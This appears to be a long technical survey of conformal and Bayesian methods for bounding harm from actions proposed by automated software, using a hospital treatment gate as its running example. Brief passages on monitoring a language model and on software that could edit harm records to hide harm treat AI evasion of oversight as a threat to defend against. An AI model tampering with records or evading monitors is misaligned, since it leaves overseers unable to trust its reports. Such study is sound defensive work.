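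Setting drugs aside for calibration also leaves fewer for training. In leave-one-drug-out calibration, the hospital fits the model 40 times, each time without one drug, and records the error on that drug. The errors then come from 40 slightly different models, so the simple ranking argument no longer applies. The jackknife+ method adds each error to the same model's prediction for C and takes the bound from the 40 sums. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) extends it to grouped records. In its original form, the jackknife+ guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, although it usually achieves about 1 − α. Guaranteeing 95% coverage therefore requires α = 0.025 and at least 39 drugs.

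### Many patients per drug

To bound one patient's severity rather than C's harm rate, the hospital needs the errors for individual patients. Pooling them all into one large calibration set can make the margin too narrow, because patients on the same drug share whatever the model got wrong about that drug. Suppose the model badly underestimates severity for one drug in ten, and the hospital has 1,000 patients on each of ten calibration drugs. There is a 35% chance that the calibration set includes none of those drugs. In that case, the 10,000 scores give a narrow margin that fails for nearly every patient on one new drug in ten.

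In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) treat groups as random draws from a population of groups. Their simplest valid method picks one record at random from each group and applies ordinary conformal prediction to those records. It ignores most of the data, so the result depends heavily on which records it picks. When they repeated it 1,000 times on one data set with 100 groups, the lower end of the 90% prediction interval ranged from −3.6 to −1.7.

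Lee and colleagues' hierarchical conformal prediction uses every record. It gives each of the K calibration drugs a share of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among that drug's patients. The remaining share belongs to C and is placed at infinity, as the new patient's share is in weighted conformal inference. The hospital then adds up the shares to find the margin in the same way. Coverage for the first patient on C is at least 1 − α if the drugs are exchangeable with one another and the patients are exchangeable within each drug. This requires the doctors to choose C's first patient the way they chose patients for earlier drugs.

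The margin is infinite if 1/(K + 1) is larger than α, so the minimum number of drugs is the same as before. With 19 drugs and α = 0.05, the margin is the largest error for any patient on any calibration drug, so adding patients can widen it but not narrow it. With 199 drugs, it is about the 95.5% quantile of the errors, with each drug counting equally.

Another of Dunn and colleagues' methods leaves out the share at infinity and gives a finite range for any number of groups, but Lee and colleagues prove that this can lower the guarantee by (1 − α)/(K + 1). For ten drugs, that means 82% instead of 90%. In their simulation with an 80% target and ten calibration groups, this method covered 76.6% of outcomes and hierarchical conformal prediction covered 85.5%. With 50 groups, the figures were 79.5% and 81.3%.

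### Failures concentrated in a few drugs

Dunn and colleagues' guarantee averages over the past groups, the new group and the new record. For the hospital, 90% coverage could mean that every drug exceeds its bound for 10% of patients, or that one drug in ten exceeds it for everyone. Up to 20% of drugs could exceed their bounds for more than half of their patients.

Lee and colleagues offer a stricter method, HCP², which uses pairs of patients on the same drug. If a drug exceeds its bound for a share p of patients, the chance that two randomly chosen patients both exceed it is p². The method limits the average of p² to α². For α = 0.1, this means that at most 4% of drugs exceed their bounds for more than half of their patients. The method then needs at least 99 calibration drugs instead of nine. It also requires all records in a group to have the same features, so the hospital's model would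 have to predict severity from the drug alone.

How much wider HCP² makes the ranges depends on the score. In one simulation, outcomes varied more for some groups than for others. When the score didn't account for this, HCP² gave much wider ranges, which cut the average failure rate from 20% to 10%. When the score accounted for the differences, the two methods gave ranges of similar width.

### Predicting the effects of unseen drugs

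These bounds are useful only if a model can predict reasonably well for drugs it has no outcomes for. *Zero-shot causal learning* (Nilforoshan, Moor and colleagues, 2023) presents such a model, called CaML. It represents each drug as a list of numbers derived from a knowledge graph, a network of facts about how drugs, proteins and diseases are connected. For each training drug, the method compares people who took it with people who did not to get a noisy estimate of its effect on each person. A single model then learns to predict these estimates from the drug's numbers and the person's medical history. Given a new drug's numbers, it can predict that drug's effects too.

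The main test used 745 drugs and insurance claims from 30.6 million Americans. The outcome was pancytopenia, a life-threatening shortage of all three types of blood cell, within 90 days of starting a drug. Nilforoshan and colleagues held out whole drugs for testing and excluded from training everyone who had ever taken one of them. Fewer than 0.3% of patients in the data developed the condition. Among patients on the test drugs, 54% of the 0.1% whom CaML ranked as most at risk developed it. The best method trained on the test drugs' records also reached 54%, and six others reached 9% to 36%.

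This is a strong result for identifying vulnerable patients. But the test drugs were already known to cause pancytopenia, not drawn at random from all drugs, so the test did not show whether CaML can tell a harmful new drug from a harmless one. An established drug's entry in a knowledge graph may also reflect years of experience with it, which would not exist for C. A second test, on cells, avoided this problem by describing 10,325 small molecules by their chemical structure. For the 20 genes that responded most, CaML's error was only 8% lower than the error of a baseline that predicted the mean.

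Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared prediction error of a simplified version, averaged over drugs and patients. The bound assumes that past and new drugs are independent draws from one population, and that effects change smoothly, on average, with the numbers describing a drug. It also assumes that the noise in the estimated effects is bounded, independent and zero on average, which hidden confounding would violate. One of the bound's main terms shrinks with the square root of the number of drugs, and unlimited patients per drug would remove only part of that term.

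CaML does not produce ranges with a guaranteed error rate. The hospital could add a conformal step using held-out drugs, but even with all 745 drugs used for calibration, the lowest error rate it could guarantee would be 1/746, or about 0.13%.

### Measured coverage on held-out actions

In *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Estimation in Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, Rakhshaninejad, Jürgens and colleagues (2025) predicted how strongly 2,068 compounds bind to 229 proteins. In one test they trained on half of the compounds, calibrated on a quarter and tested on the rest. All five conformal methods had inconsistent coverage and fell short of both the 90% and the 95% target. Part of the shortfall may be chance, because every method was tested on the same compounds. Unlike hierarchical conformal prediction, the methods also did not give each compound equal weight.

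*Partial Causal Structure Learning for Valid Selective Conformal Inference under Interventions* (Asiaee, Aryan and Long, 2026) uses experiments that suppress one gene in a cell and measure the activity of about 5,000 genes. It calibrates on about 40 of these perturbations and tests on five others. Ordinary ranges covered 88.8% of outcomes, close to the 90% target. But this figure comes from only five perturbations and excludes the 10% of genes that changed most under each one, because the method is designed for genes that a perturbation does not affect. Those large changes would matter most in a safety check.

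Asiaee and colleagues also tested a correction for calibration perturbations that are not exchangeable with the new one. It often lowered α to 0.01, where a finite range requires at least 99 scores, so only 59.8% of the ranges were finite. The correction seems larger than necessary. If four of 40 perturbations are unsuitable, the theorem as stated guarantees only 79% coverage, but an intermediate step in its proof gives about 89%. A correction based on that step would lower α only to about 0.09, and 40 scores would be more than enough.

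Neither study measured harm to patients, and there is still little evidence on coverage for unseen actions. The underlying predictions are also difficult. *VCBench* (2026), which tests models of cells, reports limited generalisation to unseen genetic and chemical perturbations.

### Whether a new drug is like earlier ones

Companies develop new drugs because those drugs differ from existing ones. A new drug may act on a protein that no existing drug targets, or treat patients whom nothing else has helped. If such differences make C harder to predict, its error will tend to rank near the top, and the bound will fail more often than its guarantee allows.

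Coverage can fall far below its target when new cases differ from the calibration data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an example from kidney disease models. Conformal sets with a 90% target covered 80% to 98% of test patients from the original data, but less than 25% of a small group from another source. The shift in that study was between patients, but a new class of drugs could differ just as much from older classes.

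The registry may also be missing the most dangerous drugs. A drug that injures its first volunteers seldom reaches thousands of patients, so most drugs with long records, unlike C, have passed early safety tests. The hospital would need to include abandoned drugs in the registry, along with the outcomes that ended their development. C is also no longer a random draw if the software proposes it because no earlier drug would do, or because it has the lowest predicted harm.

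However, the hospital could put the drugs in the registry in order of introduction and predict each one using only the drugs that came before it. The errors would then reflect how much new drugs usually differ from their predecessors. C would only have to differ from older drugs about as much as earlier new drugs differed from theirs. This method has no exact guarantee, because each prediction comes from a different model. It is probably conservative, since the early models had fewer drugs to learn from.

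The hospital could also check its bounds against recent drugs, but only roughly. If it tests 90% bounds on 30 drugs, about three should fail. But if true coverage were only 80%, there would be a 12% chance of three or fewer failures.

It might instead limit the population to drugs that work the same way as C. Exchangeability is easier to believe in a narrow class, but a class with 12 earlier drugs cannot support an error rate below 1/13, or 7.7%.

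### What the average says about C

The 95% guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all drugs, so C's bound need not have a 95% chance of being correct given everything the hospital knows about C. For example, a pharmacologist might notice that C binds to a heart protein that none of the calibration drugs affects. The bound may fail much more often for drugs with this property, even though the average over all drugs is unchanged.

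*AmbiModBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of gene perturbations, similarly argues that the number of perturbations in the training data does not show whether the data support a prediction for a particular new perturbation.

A wrong bound on C's harm rate also affects everyone who takes C. If 1,000 patients receive it, a 5% error rate means that the harm rate across all 1,000 may be above the bound, not that about 50 of them will be unlucky. The guarantee does not limit how far above the bound the harm rate can be.

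Once some patients have taken C, their outcomes can make the bound more specific. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses half of a new group's early outcomes to adjust the prediction towards that group's average, and adds the other half to the ranking of scores from earlier groups. In a simulation with a 95% target and 20 earlier groups, half of them reserved for training, hierarchical conformal prediction always gave infinite ranges. The new method gave finite ones once it had 14 outcomes from the new group. With a 90% target, the average width fell from 34 with no outcomes to 21 with 10 outcomes and 14 with 20.

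The guarantee assumes that the number of records in a group is unrelated to the outcomes in it. Drug records can easily violate this assumption, because doctors stop prescribing a drug that turns out to be harmful.

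## From a coverage guarantee to a decision to allow an action

Suppose the hospital has a valid bound for every treatment it is considering, from either weighted records or an assumption about similar drugs. The gate still has to turn these bounds into decisions. Valid bounds can lead to bad decisions when harm is rare or when the software compares many bounds and picks the most favourable one.

### When harm is rare

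If 1% of the treatments that the software proposes would push severity above 50, a model that always predicts "no harm" is right 99% of the time and so has 99% coverage. But a gate that relies on this prediction allows every harmful treatment. Upper bounds on severity have the same weakness. A 90% bound may be too low for 10% of patients, and the 1% who come to harm could all be among them.

The hospital can instead require coverage among harmful cases only, which statisticians call label-conditional coverage. It uses a model to give each proposal a harm score, collects the scores of past treatments that did harm, and sets the gate's threshold so that a new harmful proposal has at least a 95% chance of scoring at or above it. With 19 harmful cases, the threshold is their lowest score, because a new harmful case has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below all of them. At a harm rate of 1%, finding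 19 harmful cases takes about 1,900 records.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to limit average loss instead, for a procedure with an adjustable level of caution, such as the gate's threshold. Each past proposal has a loss of 1 if the gate would have allowed it and it did harm, and 0 otherwise. The hospital picks the least cautious setting at which (total loss + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α. The added 1 is the largest possible loss for the new case. With 9,999 records and α = 0.1%, the total loss can be at most 9, so if 100 of the recorded treatments did harm, the gate can allow at most nine of them. The hospital can also grade the loss, so that a death counts for more than an injury.

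Angelopoulos and colleagues tested risk control on images of gut polyps. They measured the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed, because a model that marks nothing is still right about most of an image's pixels when the polyp is small. They set a limit of 10% on the average share missed. With 1,000 calibration images, the model missed 9.87% on average over 1,000 random splits of the data.

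The hospital could also put an upper bound on the probability that an allowed treatment does harm. To compare the three approaches, suppose the hospital fixes a threshold in advance and applies it to 10,000 other records, of which 100 show harm. The gate would have blocked 95 of the harmful treatments and 1,980 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful treatments that the gate blocks | 95 of 100 | 95% |
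| Proposals that the gate allows and that do harm | 5 of 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Allowed treatments that do harm | 5 of 7,925 | 0.063% |
| 95% upper bound on the harm rate among allowed treatments | 5 harms in 7,925 | 0.13% |
| Blocked treatments that would have been harmless | 1,980 of 2,075 | 95% |

A patient about to receive an allowed treatment cares most about the harm rate among allowed treatments. Label-conditional coverage does not limit this rate, since a gate could block 95% of harmful treatments by blocking 95% of all treatments at random. Risk control, as set up here, limits harm as a share of all proposals, so if the gate allows only one proposal in ten, the harm rate among allowed treatments can be ten times the stated limit.

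The hospital can also use risk control to limit the harm rate among allowed treatments. Each allowed treatment then has a loss of 1 − α if it did harm and −α if it did not, and the average loss must be at most zero. But blocking a harmless treatment now raises the total, so more caution can mean a larger loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their original procedure can fail almost completely for losses of this kind. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees that cover them. Searching over many thresholds still adds excess risk, which Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, put at order √(log m / n) for m thresholds and n records. With 100 thresholds and 10,000 records, this is about two percentage points before any constant factor, or twice the harm rate in the example. For rare harm, it is simpler to choose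 the threshold on one set of records and compute the upper bound on another, as in the table.

### Choosing the lowest of many bounds

Suppose the software has 20 candidate treatments for one patient, each with an independent 95% upper bound on severity. Each bound fails 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Picking the treatment with the lowest bound makes a failed bound more likely to be selected, because bounds fail by being too low. If the patient would have a severity of 60 on every treatment, every failed bound is below 60 and every correct one is at least 60, so the lowest bound is wrong whenever any bound fails. That happens 64% of the time, even though each bound has 95% coverage. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in the choice between whole decision policies, where estimates that understate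 the risk are the most likely to be selected.

The hospital can protect itself by dividing the permitted error among the candidates. If each bound fails at most 0.25% of the time, the chance that any of the 20 fails is at most 5%, whether or not the failures are independent. Each treatment then needs at least 399 calibration records instead of 19. If the software generates 10,000 candidates, each one needs at least 199,999.

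### Coverage for the action that the sets select

Only the chosen treatment's bound has to be right, so a guarantee for all 20 bounds is stronger than necessary. Zheng and Jin compare several kinds of coverage for decisions like this. Let S(x, a) be the prediction set for the outcome of a patient with covariates x under action a.

- **Coverage per action:** for each action a, the set S(X, a) contains Y(a) with probability at least 1 − α.
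- **Coverage for every policy:** for any rule π that assigns an action to each kind of patient, S(X, π(X)) contains Y(π(X)) with probability at least 1 − α.
- **Policy-coupled coverage:** this holds for one particular rule, the one that picks actions by comparing the sets.

That rule, the max–min rule, finds the worst outcome in each action's set and picks the action whose worst outcome is best. If the hospital cares only about severity, that action is the treatment with the lowest upper bound on severity.

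Coverage for each action separately is not enough for this rule. Suppose the bound for A is far too low for 5% of patients, and the bound for B is far too low for a different 5%. Each bound has 95% coverage. But in both groups the rule picks the treatment whose bound is too low, so 10% of patients receive a treatment with a wrong bound.

Zheng and Jin judge a rule by the minimum utility the hospital can promise each patient, where utility is a number for how good the outcome is. At most a share α of these promises may fail, and the rule's value is the highest average promise possible within that limit. If the hospital knows only that its sets have policy-coupled coverage, the max–min rule has the best worst-case value of any rule. With the best sets that have this coverage, the hospital can make the same average promise as with the best rule found without sets.

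Requiring coverage for every policy does not lower the best average promise either. Given sets with policy-coupled coverage, we can replace the set of every rejected action with the whole scale. This makes rejected actions look worse, so the max–min rule still makes the same choices. Their sets always contain the true outcome, so no other policy can have a higher failure rate than the max–min rule.

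This argument also shows that policy-coupled coverage does not apply to rejected actions. If a doctor overrides the software and picks a different treatment, the bound displayed for that treatment may have no guarantee.

### The two-stage procedure

To achieve policy-coupled coverage, Zheng and Jin settle the rule first and calibrate afterwards. The hospital splits its records into three parts.

1. On the first part, it fits a model that predicts the distribution of outcomes for each patient and action.
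2. On the second part, it decides how much coverage to give each kind of patient, so that the average is about 1 − α. For each patient, it picks the action with the highest predicted promise at that level of coverage. The rule is now fixed.
3. From the third part, it keeps only patients who received the treatment that the fixed rule would have picked, and weights each by 1/π(a | x), where π(a | x) is the probability that doctors gave that treatment to such a patient. It then lowers the promises until the weighted share that held is at least 1 − α, counting the new patient's weight as a failure.

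The hospital fixed the rule without using the records in the third part, so the rule cannot be tuned to errors in that part. As with other weighted methods, coverage is then at least 1 − α if the hospital knows the doctors' probabilities, and approximately so if it estimates them.

The procedure needs a finite list of actions, so it does not suit software that composes new actions freely. The records must be independent draws from the population that new patients come from, and ignorability and overlap must hold for every action the rule might pick. Treatment C fails the overlap condition, and if the hospital therefore gives it the full range of 0 to 100, the max–min rule never prefers C to a treatment with an upper bound below 100.

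A more serious problem for a safety gate is that the method places its permitted errors where they most improve the average promised outcome. Suppose 90% of patients would have a severity of exactly 20 on their best treatment, while the other 10% could have any severity from 0 to 100 on any treatment. With α = 0.1, the optimal plan gives the predictable patients full coverage and the unpredictable ones none. The promised severity for the unpredictable patients is 0, yet the plan still meets the 90% average coverage requirement.

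### Simulations and the email experiment

Zheng and Jin simulated decisions with three actions and four possible outcomes, using 30,000 records and target error rates from 2% to 20%. They compared their procedure with an uncalibrated model and with an earlier method that builds a single prediction set and ignores the effect of the action. Their procedure stayed close to the target coverage even when the action probabilities were estimated, and it gave the highest average promise. The earlier method fell slightly short of the target coverage, and the uncalibrated model did not achieve it.

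The email experiment used data on 64,000 customers of a retailer, who each had a two-thirds chance of receiving a promotional email. The outcome was whether they visited the website. Sending an email had a utility of 0.9 if the customer visited and 0.1 if not. Not sending one had a utility of 0.25 if the customer visited and 0.4 if not. Both conformal methods had enough coverage, though the earlier one had more than necessary, and the new procedure guaranteed higher utility. At low error rates, the gain came from more precise predictions for customers who would get no email. At higher error rates, it came from recommending more emails.

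These results compare promised utility, not the utility that resulted from customers' behaviour. Almost every recommended email relied on a prediction set that contained only "visit". Because coverage is an average over all customers, it could hold even if most of these visits never happened, as long as few enough emails were recommended. A wrong prediction does little harm when the action is a marketing email, but coverage could also hold while a dangerous treatment is recommended.

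Bounds can have good overall coverage but fail often for one action. Suppose a rule picks A for 90% of patients and B for the other 10%, and the bound is wrong for 2% of patients on A and 32% of those on B. Overall coverage is still 95%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires coverage separately among the cases in which the rule picks each action. On two real data sets, its method had much lower error rates for individual actions than other conformal methods, while utility remained competitive. However, the method assumes that the action does not change the outcome being predicted. This is reasonable when predicting which disease a patient has, but not when predicting severity after treatment.

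### When an algorithm designs its own test cases

Sometimes the software does more than pick from a list. It learns from past results and then proposes something new, as protein engineers do when they train a model on measured proteins and use it to design better ones. The model is least trustworthy far from its training data, but that is where a designer has to look for new properties, a dilemma that Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) discuss in *Is novelty predictable?*

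In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this situation feedback covariate shift. The relation between a protein's sequence and its properties stays the same, but the choice of the next sequence depends on the training data. The usual weights for covariate shift assume that the new case is independent of those data, but here one different measurement could have led the model to propose a different protein.

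The method weights each past record by p_design(x) / p_train(x), where x is the record's sequence. The denominator is the probability that the original sampling process produces x. To get the numerator, the method replaces that record with the new protein and a trial value, refits the model, and computes how likely the design algorithm would then be to propose x. It repeats this for every trial value and keeps the values whose errors are not too extreme among the weighted errors. With plenty of data, the engineer can instead fit the model on one part and calibrate on another. The fitted model then doesn't depend on the calibration records, so the ordinary weighted method works.

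In one experiment, Fannjiang and colleagues used 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein with measured brightness. The design algorithm picked a variant with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). It was about 55 times as likely to pick a variant with a predicted brightness of 1.5 as one with 0.5 at λ = 4, and about 403 times as likely at λ = 6. With a 90% target, coverage stayed close to 90% and never exceeded 92.4%. The prediction ranges widened as λ grew. At λ = 6, with 96 or 192 training records, many ranges contained every brightness in the data set.

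The ranges widen because of the weights. Suppose the original process sampled variants uniformly and all 384 calibration records have a predicted brightness of 0.5, so each has a relative weight of 1. At λ = 4, a new variant with a predicted brightness of 1.5 has a relative weight of 55, or 12% of the total. This is more than α = 10%, so the range is infinite. At λ = 2, its share is 2%, so the range is finite. In a larger experiment on virus shells for gene therapy, almost no ranges were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7.

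The engineer has to know how likely the design algorithm is to pick each sequence, and how likely the process that produced the training data was to pick it. Some algorithms sample from an explicit formula, and for others the engineer can estimate the probabilities by simulating the algorithm many times. But if an algorithm always proposes the sequence with the best prediction, only calibration records with that same sequence receive any weight, and there are usually none.

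The original process must also have had some chance of producing any sequence the algorithm might propose. A protein that nobody has measured can therefore have a finite range if it could have been in the training sample. The guarantee is an average over designs, as with randomly drawn drugs. It cannot cover treatment C, because the hospital's doctors had no chance of prescribing it.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the approach to many rounds of design and measurement. In principle, weighting every possible ordering of the records by its probability gives valid coverage for any joint distribution that has a density. But this requires knowing the distribution, and 20 records plus one new case already have about 5 × 10¹⁹ orderings. When only the software's own selection probabilities change, most of the terms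 cancel. The calculation is still large, so the practical version uses only the last few rounds. In protein design over ten rounds, using the last three or four kept coverage on target while simpler methods fell short, although some of the ranges were infinite.

### Limiting departures from a safe policy

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues use these weights to decide how far software may depart from a policy already known to be safe. Let π₀(a | x) be the safe policy's probability for each action and π(a | x) the new policy's. The combined policy takes the smaller of π(a | x) and β × π₀(a | x) for each action, then rescales these values to add up to 1. The table shows an example with β = 4.

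| Treatment | Doctors, π₀ | Software, π | Smaller of π and 4 × π₀ | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 5% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| C | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The hospital starts with a small β, reweights the doctors' records to estimate the harm rate under the combined policy, and raises β until the estimate, plus an allowance for the new case, would exceed α. Calibration therefore includes choosing the policy. The guarantee holds on average over patients, and it allows the harm rate to exceed α by a small amount that depends on how much β could change if one record were different. The experiments used approximate weights.

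On a simulated sequence-design task, the share of unusable designs rose above 80% without this control. Moderate limits reduced that share and led to slightly better designs. However, failures were tolerable in this task, and the limits that helped most allowed more than 60% of designs to be unusable. For treatment C, the method is as cautious as it can be, because multiplying 0 by 4, or by any other number, gives 0.

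### Adaptive conformal inference

All of these methods need to know how new cases differ from old ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop this requirement by correcting the margin after each outcome. Their method keeps a working error rate α_t and updates it by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it did not, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. A lower working rate gives a wider range.

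If the working rate falls below zero, the range includes everything and cannot miss. The rate therefore stays bounded, like the running score in Safe-BOCP, here between −γ and 1 + γ. Summing the updates shows that after T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ), for any sequence of data. If the rate starts at 0.1, this limit is 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases. The main concern for a gate is too many misses, and the same argument gives a tighter limit on those. The number of misses never exceeds 10% of the cases by more than 21.

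This holds even if treatment A suddenly starts harming everyone, which the exchangeability assumption rules out. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed margin failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive margin kept coverage over two-year windows about as close to 90% as chance would allow. Coverage is harder to maintain over short runs. In an experiment by Prinster and colleagues with 70 rounds of data selection, the adaptive method lost coverage, but their weighted method maintained it.

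### Blocked actions return no outcome

The update requires the treatment's outcome, which is never observed if the gate blocks the treatment. The hospital could update only on patients it treats, and the limit on excess misses would then apply only to those patients. But after enough misses, every patient's upper bound would exceed 50. The gate would then block the treatment for everyone, as it does for patients with infinite bounds, and would keep blocking it because there would be no new outcomes to update on.

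More elaborate methods can also fail to control the error rate among selected cases. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) improves on the original method by adapting to the size of the shift and limiting errors over shorter periods. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) finds that a version of this improved method restricted to selected cases fails in this way, and proposes a method that controls the error rate among those cases in the long run.

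If outcomes arrive only some of the time, the hospital can divide each update by the probability of observing the outcome, as in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024). This doesn't work for blocked treatments, because that probability is zero. The hospital could release one in every hundred blocked treatments at random, but then it would knowingly give some patients a treatment that its gate had blocked as too dangerous. The corrections would also be erratic, since a single miss on a released treatment would lower the working rate by 0.45.

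Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that never learns whether the predictions it acted on were right. In each round it either issues a prediction set or asks for the correct answer, and it learns only from those answers. A safety monitor for a language model could work this way by sending a random share of inputs to a human expert. Over T rounds, the method asks for the answer in a fraction of about T^(−1/3) of them, which is 1% for a million rounds. With a million rounds and 100 candidate thresholds, the paper's bounds guarantee expected coverage within about five percentage points of the chosen level, counting each round in which the method asks for the answer as a miss.

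This works when an expert can supply the answer without anyone taking the action. For example, a human can judge whether a message asks for help with a crime before the model replies, but no expert can look up the severity a patient would have on treatment C. The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of inputs and answers does not depend on the system's earlier decisions. This assumption would fail if people changed their messages after seeing which ones got through.

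### The first error

Even when every outcome is observed, a guarantee on the long-run average can allow serious harm at the start. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the first 23 cases can all be misses before the working rate drops below zero and the range includes everything. A larger γ speeds up this adjustment. At γ = 0.1, two misses are enough, but the margin then swings widely after every error.

No choice of γ prevents the first miss, because the method corrects for a miss only after it has been observed. As with Safe-BOCP, a low average error rate does not protect the patient affected by that miss. An error can also end the run, for example if an automated system deletes the only copy of the hospital's records. If this happens on the first case, the average error rate is 100%.

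## Conformal calibration around a Bayesian or credal world model

An adaptive margin cannot protect the first patient on treatment C, so the gate needs a prediction that does not depend on outcomes under C. A world model can supply one because it predicts the consequences of actions, including those not yet tried.

### How records on A and B can inform a prediction for C

Suppose C is a new drug that acts on two proteins. Drug A acts on one of them and drug B on the other. In the hospital's records, A harms 20% of patients and B harms 10%. If all harm comes through these two proteins and the two effects are independent, C leaves a patient unharmed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it harms 28%.

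This number comes from the records on A and B and an assumption about how the drugs work. The harm done through each protein is part of the prediction for C and of the prediction for either A or B, so each new record on A or B also changes the prediction for C.

A rival theory might match the simple one on A and B but predict that C harms 90% of patients, because blocking both proteins at once stops the heart. The hospital's records are equally probable under both theories, so by Bayes' rule the theories' relative probability never changes, however many patients take A or B. If the hospital initially gives the rival theory a 1% probability, that probability is still 1% after a million records. The weighted average prediction for C is 0.99 × 28% + 0.01 × 90% = 28.6%.

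The two-worlds proof required a bound valid in both worlds. The Bayesian average instead depends on a judgement about how likely each world is, and we cannot use the records to correct that judgement.

### The highest harm probability among plausible theories

An average harm probability of 28.6% gives little sign that one theory predicts 90%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the highest harm probability among the theories that remain plausible. It compares the theories to a committee whose members all explain the data equally well, where one member is right but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member foresees, but the highest estimate on the committee is never below the correct member's.

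Real theories do not all fit the data equally well, so the method drops those that the data have made improbable.

1. Give every theory a prior probability. Each theory must assign a probability to any possible set of records, and a harm probability to any action in any situation.
2. After each new record, multiply each theory's probability by the probability it gave that record, then rescale so that the total is 1. The results are the posterior probabilities.
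3. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a share c of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
4. For a proposed action, take the highest harm probability among the kept theories as the bound.

The table shows five invented theories about C.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the combined posterior so far | Harm probability for C |
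|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 37.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 15% | 15.8% | 10% |
| 4 | 4% | 4.0% | 60% |
| 5 | 1% | 1.0% | 95% |

The average harm probability is about 7%. With a cut-off c of 5%, the method keeps the first three theories and the bound is 10%. With a cut-off of 3%, it also keeps theory 4, and the bound rises to 60%.

### The theorem and its proof

Let p be the prior probability of the true theory and δ the failure probability the hospital will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if c is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the true harm probability for any action in any situation. The records need not be independent, so the software can choose each treatment based on earlier results.

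The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When the true theory generates the data, this quantity never rises on average from one record to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. It starts at 1/p, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δp) is at most δ. If the chance were higher, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that level and profit on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δp. In that case, the method always keeps the true theory, because c is smaller than δp and the combined posterior never exceeds 1. The highest harm probability among the kept theories is then at least the true one.

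All the bounds are valid together as long as the method keeps the true theory. Searching 10,000 candidate treatments for the lowest bound therefore doesn't raise the failure rate, whereas it would with separately calibrated conformal bounds. But if the method drops the true theory, many bounds can fail at once.

With 1,024 equally likely theories and a failure allowance of 5%, the cut-off must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so the gate has to keep every theory with a posterior above roughly 1 in 20,000. A theory can fall below that level after few records if its predictions differ from those of the leading theory. If a dangerous theory gives each record half the probability that the leading theory gives it, about 15 records are enough to remove it. With a million equally likely theories, it would take about 25.

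But records on A and B, however many, can't remove a theory that differs from the leading one only about C. In the protein example, the dangerous rival theory has a prior of 1%, so protecting against it with a 5% failure allowance requires a cut-off below 0.05%. The method then keeps the rival theory, and the bound for C is 90%. If the hospital instead chooses a cut-off of 4%, the method drops the rival theory without any evidence against it. The bound falls to 28%, but the theorem then applies only if the simple theory is true.

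Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound for independent records. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. From some point onwards the bound is never too low, but nobody can tell when that point has come. The result also assumes that any two theories predict different data, which rules out pairs of theories that differ only about an action that was never observed.

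### When the true theory is not on the list

The theorem's most demanding condition is that the true theory has positive prior probability. If the true theory is missing, p is 0 and no positive cut-off satisfies the condition.

Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show that the posterior can then fail to settle. Suppose the coin lands heads half the time, but the only theories are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. The posterior depends on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which fluctuates so widely that each theory looks almost certain infinitely often. If heads stands for harm and the cut-off is 5%, the method drops the 60% theory whenever tails lead by eight or more. The bound is then 40%, below the true 50%, and more data does not prevent this from happening again.

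A similar difficulty affects the records of harm. As long as record-keeping works, a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when someone records harm predict the same data. If the software could edit the records, an action that hides harm would look safe under the second theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a low enough cut-off, the method will probably keep both theories until the record-keeping first fails. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the gate can therefore block the first attempt to tamper.

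### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a bandit, a decision problem in which each action, or arm, gives a random reward. There were 10 arms, each with ten known yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added a point to an arm's average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and all were equally likely at the start. Because arms share features, a reward from one arm gives information about arms the agent has not tried.

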